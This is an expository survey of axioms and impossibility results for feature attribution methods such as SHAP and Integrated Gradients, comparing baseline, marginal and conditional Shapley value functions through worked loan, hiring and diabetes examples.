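# Impossibility and tension results for feature attribution: which explanation axioms conflict, and how to choose among them

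## Attribution methods and the axioms they are asked to satisfy

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for how much it contributed to that prediction. A lender can use these numbers to tell an applicant which facts lowered their credit score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists clinical trials, intensive-care alarms and cancer diagnosis among the settings where people already rely on them. Legal requirements add to the demand. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) cites the "right to explanation" in the European data protection regulation and the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit.

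Nobody can check an attribution against a true answer. The case for the two best-known methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, therefore rests on axioms, which are properties proposed as requirements for any reasonable attribution. The supporting proofs show that the method has these properties, or that no other method does. But some of the properties are incompatible with each other, and a method can satisfy others without giving users what they wanted.

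### A loan score with two features

Suppose a lender's score is 300 points, plus 2 for every thousand of yearly income and 10 for every year in the present job. An applicant with an income of 60 thousand and five years in the job scores 470. How much of that comes from income depends on the baseline, which is the reference input, or distribution of inputs, that the method compares with the input being explained. If the baseline is an applicant with an income of 40 thousand and two years in the job, who scores 400, the first applicant is 70 points ahead, with 40 from income and 30 from time in the job.

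The score is easy to split among the features because it is a sum of one-feature functions. Separability requires that each feature in such a model get the attribution it would get if its own function stood alone, and both SHAP in its usual form and Integrated Gradients meet this requirement here. Choosing the baseline is harder. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that most deep networks have a natural one, such as the all-black image for an object recogniser. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely contain a neutral reference point, and Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary zero can be. In their linear model of height, weight and gender, with zeros as the baseline, gender gets an attribution of 0 under one coding and −10 when the other gender is coded as 1, even though the person and the predictions are the same.

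When features interact, how to divide the score between them is open to dispute. Let the score be f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂, where x₁ rates the steadiness of an applicant's income and x₂ the repayment record, both from 0 to 1. An applicant at (1, 1) scores 1, and the baseline (0, 0) scores 0. Raising only one feature from the baseline leaves the score at 0, since f(1, 0) and f(0, 1) are both 0. If the features are raised one after the other, the whole point therefore appears to come from whichever is raised second.

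### Shapley's average over orderings

The usual solution comes from cooperative game theory. A cooperative game has a set of players and a value function v that gives the worth of each group of players. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the players are a company's employees, and v(S) is the company's profit on a day when the set S of employees comes to work. For a model, the players are the features, and v(S) is the output that the method assigns to the model when only the features in S are known.

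In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the worth of the full group. Line the players up in some order, let them join one at a time, credit each with the change in v at the moment of joining, and average over all possible orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as an unbiased measure of a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. For n players,

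φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) · Σ [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ],

where the sum runs over all n! orderings and P is the set of players ahead of i in the ordering. Many papers print a sum over subsets S, weighted by |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!. It is the same quantity, since the weight is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

In the product score, suppose an absent feature takes its baseline value. Then v(∅), v({1}) and v({2}) are all 0, and v({1, 2}) = 1. Adding income first gives income 0 and the record 1, and adding the record first does the reverse, so each feature averages 1/2. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) works through the same function and then moves the baseline to (1, 0), an applicant who has the income but lacks the record. Now v({2}) is 1 and income adds nothing in either order, so the attribution becomes (0, 1). Neither attribution is a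 mistake; they differ because they compare the applicant with different people.

The exact calculation requires the value of each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n features, and Sarpong and Commey put its practical limit at around 20 features. Beyond that, software samples orderings or uses the structure of a particular kind of model.

### Three value functions

Setting absent features to one baseline is only one way to build v. Write x for the input under explanation, b for a baseline input and X for a random draw from the data. Three constructions dominate the literature:

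- Baseline Shapley values use v(S) = f(x on S, b elsewhere).
- Marginal Shapley values use v(S) = E[ f(x on S, X elsewhere) ]. The absent features come from the data without regard to the present ones.
- Conditional Shapley values use v(S) = E[ f(X) | X = x on S ]. The absent features come only from cases that match the input on S.

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) abbreviate these as BShap, RBShap and CES. Other authors call the marginal version interventional and the conditional version observational. The marginal version is the average of the baseline Shapley values computed with each row of the data as the baseline.

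A small data set shows how much the marginal and conditional v can differ. Suppose the lender has seen 100 applicants: 50 with steady income and a good record at (1, 1), 25 with steady income and a bad record at (1, 0), and 25 with neither at (0, 0). The score is still x₁·x₂ and the applicant is still at (1, 1). The marginal v for a known good record is the average score when all 100 past applicants are assigned a good record. The 75 with steady income score 1 and the rest score 0, so v({2}) = 3/4. The conditional v averages over only the 50 who actually have a good record. They all have steady income too, so v({2}) = 1.

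| Value function | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Income gets | Record gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, b = (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/12 | 5/12 |

The same formula gives three different answers for one model and one applicant. The two lower rows divide only half a point because the average past applicant already scores 1/2, and they give more of it to the repayment record because good records are rarer than steady incomes in this data. These two rows differ from each other because the features are correlated; with independent features, the marginal and conditional values would be equal. The marginal row also depends on scoring applicants with a good record and no steady income, and the data contains no such applicants.

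### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

For a differentiable model, a more direct method is to use the gradient. The attribution of feature i is then ∂f/∂xᵢ at the input, the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes. For the product score at (1, 1), this gives (1, 1). These attributions sum to 2 because they are slopes rather than shares of the output. A gradient can also miss a large effect. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0.

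Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ( b + α(x − b) ) dα.

In the flat example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 1/2. Integrated Gradients multiplies this by 2, which gives the correct attribution of 1. For the product score with baseline (0, 0), the path runs through the points (α, α), where the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂ = α. The integral is 1/2, and by the same argument the other feature also gets 1/2. These attributions match the baseline Shapley values, but the two methods can disagree on other functions. Integrated Gradients has its own precursor in economics, the Aumann–Shapley method for sharing the cost of a joint project among its users.

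### SHAP is a family of methods

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the name SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations", in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They define SHAP values as Shapley values of the conditional expectation. Since that is hard to compute, they assume independent features, which turns the conditional expectation into the marginal one. They then optionally assume a linear model, which lets them replace the absent features by their means. All three value functions appear within four lines of the paper, the last two as approximations to the first.

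The same ambiguity exists in the software. Chen and colleagues sort 24 algorithms by value function and estimation method. They class Kernel SHAP, which fits a weighted regression, as marginal. TreeSHAP, the fast algorithm for ensembles of decision trees, has a marginal variant and a "path-dependent" variant that they class as conditional.

Recent papers disagree on whether the marginal or the conditional value function is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the marginal view has come to dominate and that the most widely used packages compute it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from the same month, describes the conditional formulation as the standard. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the marginal value function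 the most common, but refers the reader to Lundberg and Lee, whose definition is conditional. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) is probably the most careful, since it notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP default to the marginal version and treats the choice as unsettled. A claim that SHAP satisfies a given axiom therefore can't be assessed until the value function is specified.

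### The core axioms

A statement of an axiom should also specify whether the axiom applies to a model or a value function. A model f takes feature values and returns a prediction, while a value function v takes a set of features and returns a number. Most of the axioms have a version for each, often under the same name.

| Axiom | What it demands | Stated for | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The attributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction | Either; v(all features) − v(∅) is that same difference | Efficiency, local accuracy, summation-to-delta |
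| Null player | A feature that never changes v gets zero | v | Dummy (in game theory), uninformativeness |
| Dummy | A feature that never changes the output of f gets zero | f | Sensitivity(b), sensitivity |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features get equal shares | v in Shapley's theorem; f in work on models, for features with equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline | Symmetry-preserving (for f) |
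| Linearity | The attributions of a weighted sum are the same weighted sum of the attributions | v in Shapley's theorem; f in work on models | Additivity |

Where the baseline is a distribution, "baseline prediction" means the average prediction over it.

The word "dummy" causes the most confusion. Game theorists use it for players who never change v, while Sundararajan and Najmi use it for features that the model never references, and Chen and colleagues warn in a footnote against mixing the two. The difference is harmless with baseline or marginal Shapley values. If f ignores feature i, switching i from a baseline value to its actual value changes no model output, so v stays the same and the null-player axiom gives i zero attribution. The difference matters with conditional Shapley values, because learning feature i can change the distribution of the features that f does use, and therefore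 change v.

Two features can likewise be interchangeable in the model f but not in the value function v, as in the lender's data. The score x₁·x₂ treats its inputs identically, and the applicant has a 1 on both, but the marginal value function has v({1}) = 1/2 and v({2}) = 3/4. The Shapley formula gives the features 1/8 and 3/8, which doesn't violate Shapley's original symmetry axiom because that axiom applies only to features that are interchangeable in v. Sundararajan and Najmi count such cases as failures of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, see nothing wrong with giving more credit to the feature whose value lies further from its average.

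Some related terms are also easy to confuse. Bilodeau and colleagues use "linear" to mean separability, the property of the additive loan score, which is narrower than linearity. In the paper on Integrated Gradients, Sensitivity(a) requires a nonzero attribution when the input and the baseline differ in one feature and their predictions differ. Completeness implies Sensitivity(a), since only one feature can account for the difference in predictions. Lundberg and Lee use a different set of axioms. In addition to local accuracy, they require missingness (a feature absent from the input gets zero) and consistency (if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every group of other features, that feature's attribution must not fall).

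### What Shapley's theorem proves

The axiomatic case for SHAP rests on a uniqueness theorem, so its exact content matters. Fix a finite set of n players, and consider every function v that assigns a real number to each subset of them, with v(∅) = 0. There is exactly one rule that turns each such v into n numbers and satisfies completeness, the null-player axiom, symmetry in v and linearity in v. It is the average over orderings. (When a model's v(∅) is not zero, one subtracts it everywhere first, which leaves all the changes in v intact.)

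This is the modern wording. Shapley himself used three axioms, which Sobolev lists in *Shapley value*: symmetry, additivity, and a form of efficiency that combines completeness with the null-player axiom by requiring the players who matter to share the whole total among themselves. According to *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, Shapley proved his original theorem only for superadditive games, in which two separate groups are worth at least as much together as apart. Model explanations often fall outside that class. For example, if a score gives one point for steady income, a good record, or both, then v({1}) + v({2}) = 2 but v({1, 2}) = 1, so the two features are worth less together than apart. Such scores require the version of the theorem that covers all v.

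The proof is short enough to see in the two-feature case. Call a game a unanimity game when a certain group must be complete to earn anything, and earns 1 if it is. Players outside the group never change v, so they get zero; players inside it are interchangeable and must add up to 1, so they share equally. The product score with baseline (0, 0) is precisely such a game for the pair, which is why 1/2 each was never in doubt. Any other v on two players is a weighted sum of unanimity games: v({1}) times the game for player 1, v({2}) times the game for player 2, and the remainder, v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}), times the game for the pair. Linearity then fixes the answer:

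φ₁ = v({1}) + ½ · [ v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) ].

With more players, the same argument works for more groups. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) later showed that, for any single game v, it is enough to impose the axioms on the games one can build by adding and subtracting restrictions of v to subsets of its players, rather than on all games.

Every version assumes that v is given, and none specifies how to construct it from a model. As Chen and colleagues put it, machine learning models are not coalitional games by default. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem also assumes a given mapping from "present or absent" to actual model inputs. Each of the three rows of numbers for the lender's applicant is the unique fair division of its own v, and the theorem does not determine which v to use. Sundararajan and Najmi direct their critique at this gap.

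Integrated Gradients also has uniqueness results. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. The paper gives four corrected versions, each of which uniquely identifies Integrated Gradients within a stated class of attribution methods.

### Fair to whom?

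People often call Shapley values fair. The word is accurate in the game-theoretic sense that they divide a total without favouritism among those who produced it. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) describes the symmetry axiom as "a fair treatment of the input features". This has no bearing on whether the model treats people fairly. If a lender's model takes 50 points off for living in the wrong district, regardless of everything else, baseline Shapley values against an applicant from a favoured district will assign exactly −50 to the district. That attribution is fair to the features even if the deduction is unjust to the applicant. Both senses of fairness can appear in the same work, because researchers who study discrimination also use Shapley values. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for example, sets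 out the Shapley axioms in an appendix to work on fair treatment.

### Three kinds of negative result

Several papers prove that attribution methods cannot do something. The proofs establish different kinds of impossibility, and the right response depends on the kind.

Some results show that two axioms conflict, so no method can satisfy both. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) show that no saliency map, meaning one number per input feature, can satisfy both completeness and a property they call weak dependence. Weak dependence roughly requires attributions to stay constant across any region where the model is linear. A designer has to give up one of the two properties or change the form of the explanation. Srinivas and Fleuret change the form by adding terms for individual neurons.

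Other results show that attributions can satisfy a consistent set of axioms and still fail to answer a user's question. For example, the models t and 3t − 2t² both go from 0 at the baseline t = 0 to 1 at the input t = 1, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for each. But at t = 1 the first model is rising and the second is falling, and a user can't tell from the attribution which model they have. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general theorem of this type. For moderately rich classes of model, someone who sees only the output of a complete and separable method cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing on questions such as whether raising a feature would raise the prediction.

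A third group of results concerns conflicts between practical requirements. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) construct continuous models for which no attribution method provides both recourse and robustness, though each is attainable alone. Recourse is a change to the input that a person could make to obtain a different decision, and robustness means that similar people get similar explanations. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) show that a ranking of correlated features cannot be at once faithful to the model, stable when the developer retrains it, and free of ties. These requirements come from what people want to do with an explanation, and the conflicts arise whether or not a method satisfies any of Shapley's axioms.

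Even specialists misread Bilodeau and colleagues' work as proving that axioms conflict. Caraker and colleagues write that it proved completeness and linearity incompatible, and Sarpong and Commey likewise present it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable demands. But the two axioms are compatible, since Bilodeau and colleagues state explicitly that SHAP and Integrated Gradients each satisfy both as they define them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question concretely and then, in many cases, answering it by running the model repeatedly on changed inputs.

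## What Sundararajan and Najmi showed, and how it has been read

Shapley's theorem takes the value function v as given, so applying it to a model requires choosing v. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) argued that the many ways of choosing v produce different attributions, that some of these attributions are counterintuitive, and that the version with a single baseline has the best axiomatic support. Their examples, which are small enough to check by hand, are part of a wider dispute, with conclusions ranging from a mild warning about the choice of v to a rejection of Shapley values for explaining models. Most of the disagreement is about whether an axiom applies to the model f or to v.

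### One prediction, many value functions

Sundararajan and Najmi start from earlier work, in which researchers all used Shapley's formula but applied it to different functions v. Some retrained the model on every subset of the features. Others kept one model and averaged its output over values of the absent features, drawn from a uniform distribution, from each feature's own distribution separately, or from some model of the joint distribution. Others switched absent features to a baseline. For TreeSHAP, the assumed distribution was unclear from the publication, and it took an email exchange with Scott Lundberg to establish that it was "the distribution generated by the tree".

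Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, made the same observation in parallel and illustrated it with a numerical example. A moving company scores job applicants on two yes-or-no features, being male and being a good lifter. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. One model recommends every man, and another recommends only men who lift well. A man who lifts well scores 1 under both models. Merrick and Taly computed his attributions exactly, so none of the differences below come from approximation.

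| Where the absent features come from | Every man: male | Every man: lifting | Men who lift: male | Men who lift: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data, given the present features (SHAP as Lundberg and Lee define it) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| The data, regardless of the present features (Kernel SHAP) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Each feature's own distribution, separately (a method called QII) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
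| A uniform distribution (an older sampling method called IME) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The totals also differ. For the model that recommends men who lift well, the four pairs of attributions sum to 0.5, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.75, because the methods differ in how they calculate the average score that they compare with the applicant's.

Two lemmas in Sundararajan and Najmi's paper connect the main versions. The first proves that conditional and marginal values coincide when features are independent. The second, less obvious lemma recovers baseline Shapley values from the conditional formula. It uses an invented distribution in which the features are independent, and each takes its value in the explained input with a tiny probability ε and its baseline value otherwise. For the lender's product score x₁·x₂, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the conditional value function is then v(∅) = ε²,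 v({1}) = v({2}) = ε and v({1, 2}) = 1. As ε shrinks to zero, these become 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the baseline value function. With a suitable invented distribution, the conditional formula therefore yields the method that Sundararajan and Najmi recommend, and they object to running it on the data, where features are correlated, rather than to the formula itself.

The attributions also depend on how much of the correlation a method removes. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and half the data is (0, 0) and half is (1, 1). The average product score is 1/2, so the marginal attributions for the input (1, 1) sum to 1/2. If every feature is drawn separately, as in QII, the pair (1, 1) occurs a quarter of the time, so the average falls to 1/4 and the attributions sum to 3/4. Marginal Shapley values remove the correlation between present and absent features but keep the correlation among the absent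 ones. People can easily overlook this difference when they describe both methods as assuming independence.

### Credit for a feature the model never uses

The main objection to conditional Shapley values is that they violate the dummy axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi's example is the model f(x, y) = y², which ignores x. Almost all of the data is split evenly between (1, 1) and (1, 2). The input to explain, (5, 5), is very rare. The average output is 2.5 and the output at (5, 5) is 25, so the attributions must sum to 22.5.

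In this data x = 5 occurs only together with y = 5, so knowing that x is 5 is enough to know that the output is 25, and v({x}), v({y}) and v({x, y}) are all 25. Whichever feature is added first gets the whole 22.5 and the other gets nothing. Each therefore averages 11.25, which gives half of the credit to a feature that the model does not use.

This breaks the dummy axiom but not the null-player axiom, because adding x to the empty set raises v from 2.5 to 25. Janzing and colleagues give an even simpler example, in which f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and the two features are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. At (1, 1), the unused x₂ gets 1/4 with the conditional value function and 0 with the marginal one. They call the 1/4 worrisome at first sight, because Shapley values are supposed to rule it out, and then resolve the paradox by writing v out as its own function. Since v depends on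 whether x₂ is present, the Shapley formula treats it correctly.

Sundararajan and Najmi concede this in a footnote, writing that their examples "do not imply that prior axiomatizations [...] are incorrect", because the axioms still hold for the conditional value function. Their criticism is that many of the axioms have no natural interpretation there. For a conditional v, the null-player axiom requires that a feature get zero attribution if learning its value never changes the expected prediction. That property is clear, but a user who reads in the documentation that irrelevant features get zero will almost certainly take it to mean something else.

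The misunderstanding can do harm in either direction. Sundararajan and Najmi describe an analyst who wants to confirm that a model makes no use of some sensitive feature. The model really doesn't use it, but the conditional attribution is large, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the model is sensitive to it. In Merrick and Taly's first model the error is reversed. The company hires purely by sex, yet the conditional attributions of 0.05 and 0.05 suggest that it gives equal weight to ability. (Some researchers want credit to flow to unused features, because it can expose a proxy.)

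### Sparse data and the diabetes study

The equal split in the y² example occurs because x = 5 and y = 5 are rare. Such rare values are normal when features are continuous. Sundararajan and Najmi study the most direct way to compute a conditional value function, which averages the model's output over all data rows that exactly match the input on the known features. If no other row shares any of the input's values, the only matching row is the input itself once any feature is known. The first feature in each ordering therefore gets the entire difference between the prediction and the average, and averaging over all orderings gives every feature the same share.

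The lender's additive score, 300 points plus 2 per thousand of income and 10 per year in the job, shows how bad this is. Suppose the average score is 400, and the applicant who scores 470 is the only person in the data with an income of exactly 60 thousand and the only one with exactly five years in the job. Learning either fact identifies the applicant, so the two features split the 70-point difference from the average equally, and each gets 35. The coefficients 2 and 10 don't affect this split. If a different model ignored income but had the same average and gave the applicant the same score, income would still get 35.

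This is a fault in an estimator, though, not in the definition of conditional Shapley values. Chen and colleagues note in their 2022 survey of algorithms that exact matching converges to the right answer as the data grow without limit, but works poorly on real data sets. In their example, if one conditions on a height of 5.879 feet, the average may include only a handful of people, or only the person whose prediction is being explained. One can instead accept near matches, assume that the features follow a Gaussian distribution, or train another model to predict the output from partial inputs. Each alternative introduces its own errors, which are hard to measure because nobody knows the true conditional expectations outside synthetic examples. So the sparsity argument shows mainly that conditional values are hard to estimate, and it leaves open whether one would want them if one could compute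 them exactly.

Sundararajan and Najmi then looked for these effects in data on 442 diabetes patients. The data contain ten features (age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood serum measurements) and a measure of disease progression a year later. They trained a lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Three features had nonzero coefficients: body mass index (399), the fifth serum measurement (291) and blood pressure (4.9). The model explained 35% of the variance.

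Sundararajan and Najmi compared four sets of attributions for 20 patients. The first was baseline Shapley values with the average patient as the baseline, which equal marginal values for a linear model. The second was conditional values computed by exact matching. The other two were smoothed conditional values, which count another patient as a match when each known feature is within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. The seven features with zero coefficients received non-zero conditional attributions. The baseline values looked very different from the other three sets, and the degree of smoothing also changed the results, for instance for the second serum measurement.

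The study shows that the dummy failure occurs on real data, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. With only 442 patients and mostly continuous features, exact matching must often leave a patient with few matches or none, and that alone would spread credit over all ten features. Correlation among the features would also spread it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give better evidence that correlation is a cause, because they modelled the features as Gaussian instead of matching rows. In their data on 25,535 people from a national health survey, body mass index still received credit for the predictions of a mortality model that did not include it.

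### Linearity, or a change of players

The claim that conditional values violate linearity uses the same small data set, with f(x, y) = y² again and a second model, g(x, y) = x. Sundararajan and Najmi treat f as a function of y alone, so y is the only player and gets the full 22.5. They treat g as a function of x alone, so y gets nothing from it. In the summed model y² + x, both features are players. Knowing the value of either one is enough to identify the case (5, 5), so they split the difference between 30 and the average of 3.5 equally. This gives y 13.25, whereas adding its attributions from the two separate models gives 22.5.

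If both features remain players throughout, however, the share of y is 11.25 in f. In g, where the difference is 5 − 1 = 4 and both features again reveal everything, its share is 2. The sum is 13.25, which is its share in the combined model. The shares must add up because the conditional expectation of a sum is the sum of the conditional expectations, so the value function of the summed model is the sum of the two value functions, and the Shapley formula is linear in v. The mismatch arose because the list of players changed between calculations.

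Sundararajan and Najmi also acknowledge, in a footnote, that conditional values satisfy linearity when both functions have the same set of features. Their example on the diabetes data confirms this. They built a forest of two small decision trees. Both trees use body mass index and the fifth serum measurement, and one also uses the sixth. Computing conditional attributions for each tree over its own features and averaging them gives a different result from the forest's attributions, but the difference disappears if the sixth measurement counts as a player for both trees.

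I would not call this a failure of linearity, then, but there is a real defect behind the wrong label.

Under the marginal value function, a coalition's value never changes when a feature the model doesn't use joins it, so adding such a feature to the game leaves the other features' Shapley values unchanged. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) show in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that adding a redundant feature to a data set can change the other features' conditional Shapley values.

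The lender's 100 past applicants illustrate their general derivation. For the product score, the conditional shares were 1/12 for income and 5/12 for the repayment record. If a column that copies the repayment record is added as a third player, the model produces the same scores, but income now gets 1/18, and the record and its copy get 2/9 each. Together, the two identical columns get 4/9, slightly more than the 5/12 the record got alone. Kumar and colleagues apply this result to fairness audits. If a harmless feature correlates perfectly with a sensitive one, two auditors of the same model can report different numbers for the sensitive feature, depending on whether they list the harmless one.

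### Monotonicity and symmetry

Demand monotonicity comes from the economics of cost sharing, where it means roughly that a customer who demands more of a service should not pay less. Applied to a model whose output never falls as some feature rises, it requires that the feature's attribution not fall when its value in the explained input rises. Sundararajan and Najmi's counterexample is f(x, y) = 100x + y, with three equally common cases, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The conditional share of y is about 16.1 at the input (1, 0) and about −7.9 at (1, 1). Raising y by one turns its attribution negative, although the model's output increases with y.

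The cause is again that y carries information about x. In this data, y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, the value worth 100 points, while y = 1 occurs with more than one value of x. The violation is genuine here, but it disappears under the marginal value function, which attributes −2/3 to y at the first input and 1/3 at the second. It does not contradict Shapley's theorem, because none of the theorem's axioms concerns the size of a feature's value. The diabetes data showed no significant violations of this kind.

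The symmetry complaint differs because it also applies to marginal values. Suppose f(x, y) = x + y, where the features are independent, x is 2 with probability p and otherwise 1, and y is 2 with probability q and otherwise 1. At the input (2, 2), x gets an attribution of 1 − p and y gets 1 − q. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the attributions are 0.1 and 0.9, even though the model treats the two features identically and both have the value 2. Sundararajan and Najmi classify this as a violation of symmetry and worry that a reader will infer an asymmetry in the model.

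Janzing and colleagues reply that the unequal shares make sense. The attributions explain why the output differs from its average. The average is 1.9 for x and 1.1 for y, so y is further from its mean and contributes more to the difference. If x were exactly at its mean, they add, one would say it contributed nothing. They also observe that the two features are not interchangeable in v. With the numbers above, v({x}) is 2 + 1.1 = 3.1 and v({y}) is 1.9 + 2 = 3.9, so Shapley's symmetry axiom doesn't require equal shares.

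The reply is convincing, and Sundararajan and Najmi's definition of symmetry supports it. They require equal shares only if the two features have the same value as each other in the input, and likewise in the baseline. With the baseline (1, 2), the baseline Shapley values for this model and input are 1 for x and 0 for y. This doesn't violate their definition, because the baseline values differ. Marginal Shapley values are an average over many baselines, including (1, 2). The natural counterpart of the baseline condition is that the data distribution treats the two features alike, and Sundararajan and Najmi agree that the marginal shares are equal when it does.

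Requiring equal shares regardless of the distribution would also conflict with the combination of separability and completeness. The model is a sum of one-feature functions, so these two axioms together require x to get 2 − 1.9 = 0.1 and y to get 2 − 1.1 = 0.9. Anyone who compares an input with a population average must therefore give up either separability or this strict form of symmetry in f.

Merrick and Taly side with the critics here. They regard the shares of 0.05 and 0.45 in the second row of their hiring example as an artefact of the input distribution, since the model needs both features equally. The distribution does cause the unequal shares, but they make sense in a comparison with all applicants, because nine in ten are men and being a man does little to set an applicant apart. Someone who wants to know the model's rule, rather than how an applicant differs from the others, needs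 a different comparison, which is roughly what Merrick and Taly end up recommending.

The same answer covers strong monotonicity, the last property on Sundararajan and Najmi's list, which requires that a feature not get a smaller attribution when its effect becomes steeper throughout. If x is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability and the model changes from √x + y to the steeper x + y, the attribution of x at x = 2 drops from about 0.032 to 0. This happens because √2 is slightly above the average of √x, while 2 is exactly the average of x. Sundararajan and Najmi's final tally for the axioms on f is as follows.

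| Demand on the model f | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | Holds | Holds | Can fail if features are dependent |
| Linearity | Holds | Holds | Holds if the players stay the same |
| Demand monotonicity | Holds | Holds | Can fail if features are dependent |
| Symmetry | Holds | Holds if the distribution treats both features alike | Holds if the distribution treats both features alike |
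| Strong monotonicity | Holds | Can fail | Can fail |
| Indifference to units (Celsius or Fahrenheit) | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Baseline Shapley values satisfy every axiom in the table, and Sundararajan and Najmi also prove that they are the only method that satisfies a particular, longer list of axioms. The table favors the baseline method, however, because several of its axioms assume a single, explicit point of comparison, so methods that compare with a population do worse on them.

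### A mistake in Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness claim

Sundararajan and Najmi also dispute Lundberg and Lee's claim that missingness, local accuracy and consistency are enough to single out the Shapley value, and that the symmetry axiom in an earlier characterization was redundant. This criticism doesn't depend on the difference between v and f. Their counterexample uses the function x₁·x₂·x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with features that are almost always 0 in the data. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/3. A rule that always adds the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ and credits each with the change it makes gives 0, 0 and 1, because the product changes only when x₃ is added.

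This lopsided rule satisfies all three axioms. The changes along one ordering add up to the total, and a feature that never changes anything gets zero. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every group as before, then it also adds at least as much to the group that precedes it in the fixed order. At least two methods therefore satisfy the three axioms, so the uniqueness claim requires restoring symmetry as an axiom. This matters little to SHAP users, because the Shapley formula satisfies symmetry in v anyway. But it shows that the published argument for SHAP had a gap even for someone who had already settled on v.

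They find a more practical fault in Deep SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's fast method for neural networks, which applies Shapley values layer by layer. If a network computes the product above as (x₁·x₂)·x₃, the outer multiplication splits the credit equally between x₃ and the inner product, so x₃ gets half and x₁ and x₂ get a quarter each. If the network computes x₁·(x₂·x₃), x₁ gets half instead. The function is the same in both cases, and applying baseline Shapley values to the whole function would give each feature 1/3.

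### Four conclusions from the same difficulty

Kumar and colleagues draw the broadest conclusion, that the game-theoretic framework is ill-suited as a general solution to measuring feature importance. They describe the choice between value functions as a catch-22, because conditional values require extra modelling and an arbitrary choice of which features count as players, while marginal values require running the model on inputs unlike its training data. They also find a problem in a case where the two versions agree. If a model multiplies independent features that average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, regardless of its own value. For x₁·x₂ at (10, 0.1), each feature gets 1/2. They advise against using the framework outside narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

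Part of this argument is weaker than it seems. Chen and colleagues point out in their 2022 survey that correlated features cause the same difficulty for many other explanation methods, and even for the coefficients of a linear regression, which can be split quite differently between two correlated features without changing the model's accuracy. The equal split of the product is also defensible, since replacing either feature with its average would reduce the output to zero. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* that existing SHAP scores can mislead decision-makers, but they propose a new definition that keeps the Shapley value.

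Janzing and colleagues fault only the conditional version. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers fed into the program. Changing one input number while leaving the rest alone is an intervention on the program, and the average output after such an intervention is the marginal value function, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. In their view, Kernel SHAP's supposed approximation was the correct quantity. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

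Their experiments add little to this. They take linear models and define a feature's true attribution as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. They find that marginal values come closer to this than conditional ones, both on simulated Gaussian data and on smartphone sensor readings. For a linear model, that formula is the marginal Shapley value, so the comparison only measures how far conditional values lie from marginal ones and could not have favoured the conditional version.

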